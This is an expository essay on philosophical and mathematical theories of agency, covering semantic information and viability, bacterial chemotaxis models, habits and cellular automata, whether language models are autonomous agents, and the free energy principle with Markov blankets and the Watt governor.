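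Food in locations 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent loses nothing if we merge those three. It still needs to distinguish them from location 1 and location 5. The three remaining possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives about 1.37 bits, so about 60 per cent of the agent's information is meaningful. Removing all of the agent's information would reduce its viability by about 22.1 bits after five steps, or roughly 9.5 bits for each bit of information it has. This ratio is favourable because the minimum work physically required to acquire a bit of information is the same as the minimum required to reduce entropy by a bit.

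Meaningful information can also do harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Scrambling its information would help it survive, so the information has negative value, but the amount of semantic information is still positive because the information affects survival. The measure can therefore describe a system that behaves badly by its own standard. The 2009 definition had trouble with such systems if one took its clause about adaptive change literally.

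A high value is not enough for agency, though. If glass vases of different shapes are shipped in foam cases cut to fit them, swapping the vases between cases will cause more of them to break. Each vase's shape carries information about its case, and losing that information shortens the vase's existence, but the vase doesn't do anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the measure handles this example better. It leaves the initial state alone and scrambles the new information that the system picks up from its environment over time. This would make a bacterium that samples the water as it swims less likely to survive, but it wouldn't affect a vase, which picks up no information it needs.

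A thermostat constantly picks up new information. If we scramble its readings, the room becomes uncomfortable but the thermostat lasts just as long, so the information has no value to the thermostat, as definitions based on self-maintenance require. If the owner threw out thermostats that read wrongly, the information would have value, because accurate readings would help the thermostat survive. The measure gives the size of the effect on survival, but doesn't show whether the effect comes from the system's own organisation or from someone else's preferences.

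Kolchinsky and Wolpert also leave several choices to the scientist, including the boundary of the system, the length of time, the initial probabilities and the viability function. They had criticised other theories for assigning a system's goal from outside, and they acknowledge that theirs seems open to the same complaint. They reply that a viability function, unlike a utility function, is available for every physical system, and that staying in existence is almost always necessary for achieving anything else. They also hope to derive viability from the system's own dynamics, and to make the other choices by maximising semantic information. Until somebody does this, the measure gives precise results that depend on a standard supplied by the scientist.

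Low entropy also does not guarantee survival as the same individual. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so turning into a rhinoceros need not lower a person's viability by this measure. The obvious alternative is the probability that the system is in its viability region, but nobody can specify that region for even one bacterium.

### Two ways for a bacterium to find food

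Computer models let researchers examine systems whose viability region is known, because the modeller wrote all the rules. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo built one in 2010 to study chemotaxis, the movement of a cell towards or away from a chemical.

*E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so its runs up the gradient last longer. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they cannot use as food. This suggested that surface receptors control the swimming whether or not it benefits the metabolism. Most later models assumed this kind of chemotaxis, which is called metabolism-independent.

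In the 2010 model, a simulated protocell has a very simple metabolism, and the state of that metabolism affects how often the cell tumbles. The cell has no separate receptor for each chemical. The simulated cells gather where they can feed and avoid a substance that interferes with their metabolism. They also respond less to one food when another already supplies what they need. Egbert and colleagues offered the model as a proof of concept. It doesn't show how common such behaviour is in real bacteria, although experimenters have reported several cases in which chemotaxis depends on metabolism.

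The two mechanisms can produce the same path through the water, and in an environment where the attractive chemical is always food, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure might give them the same score. They would behave differently if a harmless but useless chemical fit the receptor for sugar. A cell with metabolism-independent chemotaxis would swim to the chemical and starve there, while a cell with metabolism-based chemotaxis would not stay. If a new food appeared that fit no receptor, only the cell with metabolism-based chemotaxis would find it.

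Barandiaran and colleagues left open in 2009 how an agent as a whole, rather than a fixed controller inside it, could regulate what it does. Metabolism-based chemotaxis bears on this question because the process that needs protecting also does the steering. Ordinary *E. coli* looks more like a cell with a device attached, although natural selection has matched the device to the cell's needs. It seems reasonable to still call *E. coli* an agent, since its swimming normally keeps its metabolism supplied, but one with a looser connection between norm and behaviour, which makes it easier to fool. The looser connection also has advantages, such as letting a receptor detect a poison before it does the damage that a metabolism would have to suffer before responding.

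### Habits and moving patterns

Barandiaran and colleagues suggested that a habit might have conditions for its own continuation, as a metabolism does. One test uses a simulated robot whose sensors and motors connect to an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", a kind of record of which combinations of sensing and movement have occurred and what followed them. When the robot comes near a combination it has been in before, the medium pushes it to do what it did then. Each repetition strengthens that part of the record, and parts the robot doesn't revisit fade.

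The robot may eventually settle into a loop, such as approaching a light, veering off and coming back. The loop lasts only because the robot keeps performing it, and the robot keeps performing it because earlier repetitions changed the medium. The habit is therefore precarious in much the same way as a cell. Defenders of habit-based agency argue that some structures in the simulation count as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them persist.

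On this view, the habit is the candidate for agency, and the robot's body is part of the habit's environment. The robot would remain if the habit died out, just as a dish of chemicals remains after the cell in it dies. This strange result follows from making self-maintenance a criterion for agency without also requiring life.

The claim about adaptation is less secure than the claim about individuality. If someone moves the light and the loop shifts to a new position, the habit may have regulated its relation to the world so as to survive. Alternatively, the old habit may have faded and the medium, which strengthens whatever the robot repeats, may have formed a new one nearby. We would need a criterion for when a changed habit is still the same habit to decide between these descriptions. The comparison with chemotaxis helps by drawing attention to whether the habit's own condition causes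 the change or whether a rule that the designer built into the medium does.

Cellular automata are simpler still. They are grids whose cells all update their state from their neighbours' states by the same rule. The best known is the Game of Life, in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A pattern of five live cells, the glider, rebuilds its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, although the cells themselves do not move. According to Biehl, Randall Beer produced one of the most complete formal treatments of an agent so far in 2014, when he worked out how Maturana and Varela's ideas apply to the glider, including what it can perceive. Beer did not define in general which patterns count as individuals, and Biehl attributes this to difficult cases in which a pattern briefly loses its closed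 organisation or turns into a different one.

Most collisions destroy gliders. Hamon and colleagues looked for sturdier patterns in Lenia, a family of cellular automata with continuous states. They ran an automated search over rules and initial conditions for compact patterns that would move and keep their shape when they hit obstacles. The search found patterns that deform against an obstacle, recover and continue, often in a new direction. Many also withstood kinds of disturbance that the search had not included.

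These patterns have no sensors or motors, and every cell of the grid obeys the same rule, so they are good evidence that sensing and moving can arise without special parts for either. It is harder to say whether they are adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. A pattern that recovers after a collision might be responding to danger, or it might just be able to return from a wide range of deformations. One test would be to compare its responses to two equally large disturbances, only one of which pushes it towards break-up. The patterns also don't have to find anything in order to persist, because the grid never runs out of energy or wears out, whereas a bacterium spends most of its time finding what it needs to survive.

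### Storms, flames and droplets

A hurricane and a candle flame are both good candidates for self-maintenance. Tomczyk describes each as a unity that interacts with its environment, and asks how the two differ from a bacterium. The flame is perhaps the stronger candidate, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen.

Neither a flame nor a hurricane shows adaptive regulation. A flame short of wax or a fire short of air does nothing different to get more. A hurricane changes its own conditions, but often in ways that weaken it, as when its winds stir up cooler water from below. Surrounding winds largely determine its path. One might say that a hurricane has something like a viability region, with warm water inside and cold land outside, but it cannot detect which way it is heading.

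Tomczyk also mentions the biologist Howard Pattee's criterion, that action exists only where a system can select between alternatives. Otherwise there is just a sequence of states that follows from the laws of nature. This criterion includes the bacterium, which can run or tumble, and excludes the flame, which can only burn. But Tomczyk notes that it seems to require a kind of causation beyond those laws. Requiring adaptivity excludes the flame without this commitment, since a cell's choice between running and tumbling can be entirely governed by the laws and still depend on whether its situation is getting better or worse.

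Self-propelled droplets are a harder case. Chemists can make drops of oil that react with the surrounding water, creating differences in surface tension that push the drops along. The movement carries them away from their waste products and into fresh solution, which keeps the reaction going. Some droplets also move along chemical gradients in a way that looks very like chemotaxis. Because the reaction and the movement support each other, these droplets seem to satisfy the conditions that exclude the flame and the storm.

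The criterion of individuality decides the droplet's case. If the reaction stops, the drop stops moving but remains a drop, because surface tension holds it together as it does a raindrop. The reaction doesn't make the drop's boundary, and it uses up the fuel inside the drop without replacing it. The cycle of reaction and flow does end when the reaction stops, so a defender of the droplet's agency could say that the cycle is the individual and the drop is just where it happens. The same argument can be made for treating the habit, rather than the robot, as the agent. It is more plausible for the habit, because a habit can strengthen the record it depends on, whereas the droplet's cycle only uses up its fuel.

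### People with machines, and groups

The individuality condition is also the contentious one for combinations of people and devices. Tomczyk considers a person using a phone or a computer to solve a problem. The person and the device continuously affect each other, and their contributions are hard to separate. Philosophers call this an extended cognitive system. Tomczyk argues that such a system meets all three conditions for agency because it sets its own boundary, is the source of its own activity and pursues something of value to it. Since the whole system isn't alive, Tomczyk concludes that an agent doesn't have to be alive.

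Tomczyk acknowledges, however, that it is the person who maintains a boundary, starts the activity and cares about the result. Tomczyk replies that the definition doesn't specify where in the system these features have to be located. But if an agent only needs a part that meets the conditions, then a person and the chair she is sitting on make an agent too. The combination itself should have to meet them. Most people who use a phone to find a restaurant have no need to keep the person-phone system in existence, and they end it by putting the phone away. Finding the restaurant may be a success for the person, but it doesn't keep the combination going. Most extended systems therefore fail the 2009 definition's requirements of individuality and of having a norm of their own. Someone with a pacemaker is a better example, because the device keeps the heart beating and the person keeps the device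 in working order.

Tomczyk also relies on an argument by Fred Cummins about the kitten that its mother warms. If we treat mother and kitten as one system, the source of the warming is inside it, and the family seems to be an agent. Cummins concludes that the observer's perspective affects where an agent's boundary lies. This is awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues, who introduced the individuality condition to avoid such dependence on the observer. They could reply that choosing to look at the family doesn't make it a self-maintaining network. To be one, the processes in mother and kitten would have to sustain one another, and here it is mostly the kitten that depends on the mother.

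Groups such as clubs and companies raise a similar problem. John Mingers objects that an autopoietic system produces its own parts, but a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating acts of communication as the parts. On his account, each communication gives rise to others, and the group lasts as long as they continue. Mingers answers that people produce communications, and that Luhmann never explains how. Tomczyk sides with group agency but admits that the living members are directly responsible for the group's norms and activity. The case for group agency seems better than the case for a person with a phone, since an organisation can recruit members and raise money to keep itself going, and can fail at both.

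### Language models and the charge of biological bias

Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies usually train them further to give useful answers. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the three conditions to them in *Transforming Agency* (2024) and concluded that the models are not autonomous agents. A language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity doesn't produce it, and it fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own goals. It also partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition because it isn't the origin and continuing source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros call it a "library-that-talks", but they think it changes the agency of the people who use it.

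Rafiee and Sutton (2026) reach a similar view in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* by asking whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard of evaluation comes from the system itself.

| Kind of system | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where its standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning and language models | It relies on outside signals | People's labels or text |
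| Rule-based planning | It checks whether it has met a fixed condition | People who specify the goal |
| Control systems, such as a thermostat | It measures its distance from a target at each moment | People who set the target |
| Reinforcement learning | It learns how good its actions were from their later consequences | People who define the reward |

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, comes closest to what enactivists want. But someone else defines the reward, so all four cases lack the enactive kind of autonomy. Rafiee and Sutton mention methods that loosen this dependence, for example by rewarding a system for improving its own ability to predict, though a designer still chose to reward that improvement.

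Putting language models in the first row is a simplification. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes how developers fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback and connect them to tools for searching the web or running laboratory equipment. Such a model can evaluate its progress on a task to some extent. It therefore does better on the first question but not on the second, because developers and users still provide the standard.

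Precariousness is a clearer obstacle. A language model's parameters can sit unused on a disk for years without changing, so in this respect the model resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's rock. Companies withdraw models that perform badly, so a model's survival does depend on its performance, as the thermostat's did when it had a demanding owner. But in both cases the dependence comes from people's decisions, and the system's organisation would not fall apart if it performed badly. A machine that broke down unless it earned or found the resources for its own operation would be a harder case. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as possibilities.

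A critic can reply that the test is biased towards biology, because it is based on the living cell as the model of an agent and its criteria are the cell's most distinctive features, which computers lack. Tomczyk raises a related worry about "biocentric thinking" when considering whether only a living part can give a system genuine values. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid the issue by not making agency depend on life, consciousness or autopoiesis. They define an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its own history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment, and that can form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may go on to try opening other things.

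Even by this standard, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found that the language models of the time were not yet agents, because people prescribed what the models learned and how. They were more sympathetic to an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), in which language models controlled characters in a simulated town, each with its own memories and plans. They think one can argue that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues didn't claim this.

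The alternative also has problems. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but aren't authentic in the way an agent has to be, because their reactions depend on the kind of organism they are and not on what they have individually learned. This excludes bacteria, so the definition describes a more sophisticated sort of agent. They also allow the initial goals to come from a designer, or metaphorically from "mother nature", so they don't explain what makes something a goal of the system in the first place, which self-maintenance was supposed to do. The charge of bias has some force against anyone who claims that self-maintenance is the only possible source of norms, because the conditions themselves don't establish this. It has less force as a reason to drop the requirement that an agent's norms be its own, unless the critic can say where else a machine's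 own norms would come from.

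## Agency as inference across a boundary

Self-maintenance gives an agent norms of its own, but critics suspect that the idea depends too much on the living cell. The free energy principle starts from assumptions that don't refer to cells or life. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) notes that theories in biology usually ask what things must do in order to exist, and asks instead what things must do if they exist. It answers that anything with a lasting boundary of the right sort will look as if it is inferring the state of the world beyond that boundary. If this kind of inference were enough for agency, anything with such a boundary would be an agent.

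### Random motion and a steady state

The derivation starts with an equation for anything that changes partly by rule and partly by chance:

```
dx/dt = f(x) + w
```

Here *x* is the joint state of a thing and its surroundings. The flow *f(x)* is how fast and in what direction that state tends to change, and *w* is a random fluctuation. Friston and colleagues assume that the whole system has a steady state, in which *x* keeps moving but the probabilities of its possible values stay the same. For example, the temperature of a living room might go up and down all winter but be near 20 degrees for the same share of each week.

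In a steady state, the flow has to offset the fluctuations, which would otherwise spread the probabilities out. Suppose a room is *x* degrees warmer than usual, and *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. Using natural logarithms, the surprisal of *x* is x²/2 plus a constant, and its slope is *x*. For fluctuations of a suitable strength, the flow has to be −*x*, so a room two degrees too warm cools twice as fast as a room one degree too warm. The flow runs down the slope of surprisal, towards more probable states.

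In a system with more than one variable, part of the flow can also circulate among equally probable states, like a marble circling the side of a bowl at a constant height. Apart from a correction term, any steady-state flow combines descent and circulation.

### Four kinds of state

Next, we divide the variables into four groups according to what can directly affect them.

| Kind of state | Example in a bacterium | What can directly affect it |
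|---|---|---|
| External (*e*) | Sugar in the water | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory (*s*) | Receptors on the surface | External, sensory and active states |
| Active (*a*) | Flagella | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal (*i*) | Inner chemistry | Sensory, active and internal states |

External and internal states never affect each other directly. The sensory and active states between them are the candidates for a Markov blanket, which we can call *b*. They are a Markov blanket if they satisfy this equation:

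```
p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) × p(i | b)
```

The vertical line means "given", so the equation expresses the independence that makes *b* a blanket. The table shows which things affect which, while the equation describes what someone could learn about one thing from another. Friston and colleagues derive the equation from the table by restricting the circulating part of the flow, and critics dispute how often real systems meet those restrictions.

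### From an internal state to a belief

Each blanket state has a most probable external state and a most probable internal state. If each blanket state has a different most probable internal state, we can work back from the internal state to the blanket state, and then to the probabilities of the external states. Friston and colleagues define the internal state's "belief" as these probabilities, and acknowledge that the definition is a stipulation. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a belief in this technical sense from an ordinary belief, which has a content that can be true or false.

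Suppose the variables all follow bell curves centred on zero, and the blanket has a standard deviation of 1. Given a blanket value *b*, the mean (and most probable) external state is 0.8*b* and the mean (and most probable) internal state is 0.4*b*, so the mean external state is always twice the mean internal state. If *b* is 1.5, the mean internal state is 0.6 and the mean external state is 1.2. If the external state also has a standard deviation of 1 overall, its variance once we know *b* is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so the full belief about the external state is a bell curve centred on 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

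The doubling is part of how we read the internal state, and nothing in the system has to perform it. We could read almost any internal state in a similar way. If the mean internal state were −0.4*b*, we would multiply by −2, and if it were 0.001*b*, we would multiply by 800. In this example, the method fails only if the mean internal state doesn't vary with the blanket.

The belief also belongs to the most probable internal state, which may differ from the actual one. If a fluctuation has pushed the internal state to 1.0 while *b* is 1.5, doubling the internal state gives 2.0, a poor estimate of an external state whose mean is 1.2.

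### Variational free energy

Variational free energy comes from statistics and machine learning, where it helps with a practical problem. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the example of knocking on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Bayes' theorem gives the exact probability that the melon is ripe given the sound. But to use it, we need the overall probability of that sound across every condition the melon might be in, and in realistic problems this is often too hard to compute. Variational inference starts instead with a guess, *q*, chosen from a manageable family of distributions, and adjusts the guess to reduce the free energy:

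```
F = E_q[ ln q(e) − ln p(e, b) ]
  = D( q(e) ‖ p(e | b) ) − ln p(b)
```

For the melon, *e* is its ripeness and *b* is the sound. *E_q* means an average weighted by the guess, and *p(e, b)* is the generative model. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the exact answer and is never negative. The last term, −ln *p(b)*, is the surprisal of what we observed. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprisal, and the two are equal when the guess matches the exact answer.

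In the bell-curve example, a blanket value of 1.5 has a surprisal of about 2.04. The correct belief, centred on 1.2, has a divergence of zero, so its free energy is also about 2.04. If someone forgets to double the internal state and centres the belief on 0.6, with the same spread, the divergence is 0.6² ÷ (2 × 0.36), or 0.5, and the free energy rises to about 2.54.

Free energy is also the sum of complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from what was probable before the observation, and inaccuracy is how badly the belief predicts the observation. For the correct belief, complexity is about 0.91 and inaccuracy is about 1.13. A belief that predicts the observation well can still have high free energy if it was very improbable before the observation.

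Friston and colleagues define the internal state's belief as the exact answer, so the divergence is always zero and free energy equals surprisal. The flow tends to reduce surprisal, so it also tends to reduce free energy. They interpret the internal part of this flow as perception and the active part as action, because active states can change the sensory states. This is the basis for active inference, a family of models in which perception and action both minimise free energy.

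In statistics, variational inference starts with a wrong guess and improves it by reducing the divergence. This definition leaves no divergence to reduce, so it removes the step in which inference happens. Friston and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether calling the process inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They reply that the most probable paths of the internal and active states are also the paths of a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy readings. This is a better argument than the stipulation, because a filter does make inferences when an engineer runs one. But it shows only that two sets of equations match, so anything else that obeys those equations would also count as a filter.

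### A wall between two rooms

If a wall separates two rooms, we can label the air on the left internal, the left face of the wall active, the right face sensory and the air on the right external. Heat passes only between adjacent parts, so the rooms affect each other only through the wall. For simplicity, we assume the whole wall has one temperature. When the wall is *b* degrees warmer than usual, the right-hand room is on average 0.8*b* degrees warmer than usual and the left-hand room 0.4*b* degrees warmer.

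When the wall is 1.5 degrees warmer than usual, the most likely temperature of the left-hand room is 0.6 degrees above normal, which encodes the "belief" that the other room is about 1.2 degrees above normal. If a draught chills the air on the left, the air returns towards its most likely temperature and also changes the temperature of the wall. We can describe the first effect as updating a belief and the second as acting.

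Nobody would call the air an agent. The derivation establishes only that one side of a boundary carries information about the other and tends to return to its usual states. Friston and colleagues say that the principle applies straightforwardly only to things with more internal states and more active states than sensory ones. This condition doesn't exclude the room, because we can measure the temperature of the air and of the left face at as many points as we like.

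Friston and colleagues point out that the description also works in reverse. If we swap internal states with external ones and active states with sensory ones, we can describe the outside as tracking the inside. So if a bacterium infers the state of its pond, the pond also infers the state of the bacterium. The description therefore lacks the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require for agency.

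Ramstead and colleagues could accept all this. They present the principle as a modelling method and claim only that such systems look as if they are estimating the causes of their sensory states. The wall is therefore a counterexample to a definition of agency based on the principle, not to the principle itself. This distinction is easy to miss because Friston and colleagues call the result "a physics of sentience".

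### Do organisms have Markov blankets?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the derivation on the simplest systems that might satisfy it, in which the variables are weakly connected and each responds in proportion to the others. They found that the pattern of influences in the table does not guarantee a Markov blanket.

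We can see why by replacing the wall with a heating pipe that warms both rooms but is hardly affected by either. The rooms still have no direct contact, but both are warmer if the pipe was hot an hour ago, and we can't fully infer its earlier temperature from its present one. So even when we know the pipe's present temperature, learning that the left-hand room is warm makes it more likely that the right-hand room is warm. If all three temperatures settle at the same rate with equal random disturbances, and the pipe's effect on each room is as strong as the room's own tendency to settle, the rooms' temperatures still have a correlation of 0.2 once we know the pipe's present temperature. With a tenth of that effect, the correlation is only about 0.0025, which fits Aguilera and colleagues' finding that a blanket can be a good approximation when connections are very weak.

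The derivation also has an even stricter requirement, that no circulating flow link certain groups of states. In the systems Aguilera and colleagues studied, this requirement is met only if groups of states affect each other equally in both directions. Active states also cannot directly affect external states, and sensory states cannot directly affect internal states. A bacterium seems to violate all three conditions. Sugar affects its receptors much more than the receptors affect the sugar, its flagella push directly on the water, and its receptors send signals directly to its internal chemistry.

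The wall meets these conditions much better than a bacterium does, even though they were supposed to describe living things. Heat passes through the wall equally readily in both directions, and each layer exchanges heat only with its neighbours. In a simple linear model with equal random disturbances and heat capacities, the wall is an exact Markov blanket with no circulation across it.

Aguilera and colleagues also found that the map from internal to external states doesn't require a Markov blanket. In the bell-curve example, we can double the mean internal state whether or not the internal and external states remain correlated once we know *b*. The map only requires both averages to vary with *b* in a suitable way. A blanket ensures that the internal state contains no information about the outside beyond what the blanket contains, but interpreting the internal state as a belief doesn't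 depend on this.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that the pattern of influences does not generally guarantee a blanket, and they work out exactly when it does for systems with a Gaussian steady state. For linear systems with the restricted flow that Friston and colleagues assume, a blanket requires a certain sum of products to be zero. Each product multiplies a measure of the circulation between a sensory state and an external state by a measure of the statistical link between that sensory state and an internal state. The sum is zero if no sensory state has both circulation with the external state and a statistical link to the internal state.

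Heins and Da Costa argue that this condition is likely to hold in large systems where each variable interacts with only a few others. Suppose two lists each have 1,000 entries, and five entries in each list, chosen at random, are non-zero. The chance that no position is non-zero in both lists is about 97.5 per cent. For lists of ten entries with two non-zero entries each, it is only 62 per cent. Cells, neurons and flocks of birds are large systems whose parts interact mostly with their neighbours, so they may satisfy the condition more often than the small systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied.

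But an organism's connections are not random. A receptor is useful because it links the outside to the inside, so the overlaps that prevent a Markov blanket may be most common at the organism's surface. Heins and Da Costa say that whether this kind of sparseness is a fair assumption depends on what one expects real systems to be like, and they call for tests on realistic models.

Friston and colleagues also reply by considering whole histories instead of single moments. Given the starting states and the blanket's full history since then, the internal and external histories are independent, which follows directly from the pattern of influences. In the pipe example, a complete record of the pipe's temperature removes the remaining correlation. This version also needs no steady state, which matters for organisms that grow and age. But an internal state can then match what the blanket reveals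 only if it somehow retains the relevant parts of the blanket's past.

### When almost everything has a blanket

Another objection is that some systems have no lasting boundary. Raja and colleagues, as summarised by Ramstead (2022) in *One person's modus ponens*, argue that the free energy principle describes only systems that have a Markov blanket. They conclude that it doesn't describe some interesting systems, such as candle flames, which lack a Markov blanket because their boundaries constantly change.

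Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the claim that such systems have no blanket. He cites a 2022 proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a "soft" blanket, which lets some influence through, approaches 1 as systems get larger. The blanket index, which measures how far a boundary is from perfect, tends to zero as the system grows. Ramstead thinks this approach may be able to handle boundaries that move and material that comes and goes.

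If he is right, blankets are so common that the principle applies very widely, but having one does little to identify a system as an agent. Aguilera and colleagues argue instead that suitable blankets are rare. If so, requiring one may exclude many organisms and still count the wall as an agent.

### Averages and what actually happens

Even in a system with a suitable blanket, the principle may explain little about how the system behaves. The derivation connects free energy to the average flow for each blanket state, which is the average rate of change across all the times the blanket is in that state. Aguilera and colleagues show that this average differs from the rate at which the most probable state changes over time, although some presentations of the principle treat the two as the same.

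A child's swing moves fastest at its lowest point, but its average velocity there is zero because it is moving forwards half the time and backwards the other half. To predict where the swing is going, we need to know which way it came from, and we can't recover that from the average.

Aguilera and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. When they calculated the path a system would take by following the average flow, small errors accumulated and the path drifted away, but the most probable state did not drift. This happened even when they made the fluctuations very small and let the agent observe its surroundings without affecting them. In an example with two variables, the system spirals inwards to rest while the average flow points outwards. The weaker claim that systems minimise free energy only on average doesn't solve the problem. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to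 saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which doesn't help much in predicting what any one animal will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some minimal notes on notation and minima*, accept the mathematics but deny that the principle ever depended on equating the two quantities. They trace the confusion to poor notation in an earlier paper. They also argue that the internal and external flows are related but not the same. For example, one set of arrows on a page might point straight at the centre while another circles it. Rotating every arrow by a quarter turn converts one set into the other, and both have the same point of rest, but an object following the arrows would take a very different path in each.

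They add that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. This clears the principle of inconsistency but makes it less useful for defining agency. A definition of agency should distinguish systems that do something from systems that can merely be described as doing it, and on this reading the principle doesn't. Friston and colleagues accept a similar limit when they compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. In their view, there is no falsifiable theory of a particular system until somebody proposes a specific generative model for it.

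### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object to how the idea of a Markov blanket has changed. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for working with networks of probabilities. In such a network, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Anyone trying to infer that variable can ignore everything outside its blanket, which saves a lot of computation in a large network. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket, and it is part of the model, not part of the thing it represents.

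Bruineberg and colleagues use the name "Friston blanket" for a boundary that is supposed to exist in the world, between an organism and its surroundings. One of their main examples is Friston's 2013 simulation, in which particles move through a fluid and affect one another over short distances. A third of the particles cannot exert electrochemical influence on the others. The particles gather into a blob, and Friston picks out a blanket using a table of their electrochemical influences at the end of the run. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this treats a record of physical forces as if it were a network of probabilities.

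Whether a system has a blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Heat passes straight through a bacterium's membrane, so if we add temperature to the simplified model, the receptors and flagella no longer form a blanket, even though the bacterium hasn't changed.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that supporters of the principle face a dilemma. If blankets are only modelling tools, they cannot settle where an organism or a mind ends. If blankets are real boundaries, a further argument has to show that they are, and the conclusion rests on that argument rather than on the mathematics. Ramstead and colleagues choose the first option when they say that the principle involves no metaphysical claim about what things really are. But Ramstead seems closer to the second when he writes that a physical thing must be separable from its environment, and that being separable means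 having a blanket.

Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". When a brain monitors the body's organs, for instance, their states count as external even though they are inside the body. This reading makes the mathematics easier to understand, but it also means one organism can contain many Markov blankets.

Finding blankets automatically would reduce the modeller's role. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), by Jeff Beck and Ramstead, describes an algorithm that observes small components and labels each as part of an object's interior, boundary or surroundings. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges material with its environment. In simple numerical tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, a burning fuse and a Newton's cradle (a desk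 toy with a row of swinging balls). This is progress on Raja and colleagues' problem of changing boundaries. But the algorithm is designed to find objects, and some of the objects it found, such as the fuse and the cradle, are not agents.

### The Watt governor

The Watt governor is a more demanding test of whether inference is enough for agency because, unlike a room's air, it controls something. It consists of two weighted arms on a spindle that a steam engine turns. If the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If a heavy load slows the engine, the arms drop and open the valve. Philosophers often use the governor as an example of successful control without any internal representation of the world.

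In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg constructed a generative model of a steam engine for its governor. From this model they derived equations for "perception" and "action" that describe the governor as reducing its prediction errors. On this description, the governor carries out active inference, although it contains only arms, weights and a linkage. They conclude that the generative model is implicit, and that the person describing the governor attributes it to the governor.

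The governor passes the test more convincingly than the wall, because it corrects errors and has a clear division between sensing and acting. But the engine's makers chose the correct speed, and the governor does nothing to keep itself in existence. If its linkage is slightly bent, it will settle at a different speed. We can then write another generative model that predicts the new speed, and the governor will fit that model as well as it fit the old one. The warped thermostat posed the same problem for Nagel, and describing the behaviour as inference doesn't solve it.

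A supporter of the inference view can consistently accept the governor as a very simple agent, but must then accept the thermostat and many other feedback devices too. Baltieri and colleagues conclude instead that being able to describe a system as predicting things doesn't show that it is cognitive. The same seems to be true of agency, because anyone who knew how the governor worked could describe it this way, and the description added nothing to what the governor could do.

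### What a blanket can contribute to a definition

A Markov blanket is most useful for the condition of individuality. It defines exactly what it means for a system to interact with the world only through a particular set of variables, and an algorithm that finds blankets could suggest where to look for individuals. But the glass of a sealed jar can be a blanket for the gas inside, and the gas is not an individual by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. So having a blanket is not sufficient for individuality, and it may not be necessary either if organisms have only approximate blankets.

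A Markov blanket can't establish interactional asymmetry, because the mathematics works equally well with inside and outside swapped. It can't establish a norm either. In a steady state, low surprisal means only that a state is typical of the system, and typical states may be harmful, as they may be for someone who has been ill for years.

The internal-to-external map helps by making precise the idea that an internal state carries information about the world. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test can then show whether that information helps the system persist. If we scrambled the correlation between the two rooms, the air on the left would last just as long, but a bacterium whose receptors no longer matched the sugar around it would probably starve. The difference comes from the bacterium's precariousness, which is not part of the definition of a blanket.

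Defining agency by inference alone therefore requires a more demanding kind of inference. The governor responds to the engine's present speed, but it doesn't compare the results of opening the valve with those of keeping it shut. A stricter definition could require a system's generative model to include the future results of its own actions.

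## Agency as inference about the future

The mathematics of inference fits a steam engine's governor, but few of the people who use that mathematics want to call the governor an agent. Beni and Friston, for example, accept that we can describe a cooling cup of tea as minimising free energy, and they look for what separates the tea from a person. They and other defenders of the free energy principle argue that an agent also makes inferences about its own actions and their consequences.

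### Kinds of particle

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) express this condition mathematically in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They call anything with a suitable Markov blanket a particle, whatever its size, and draw three distinctions.

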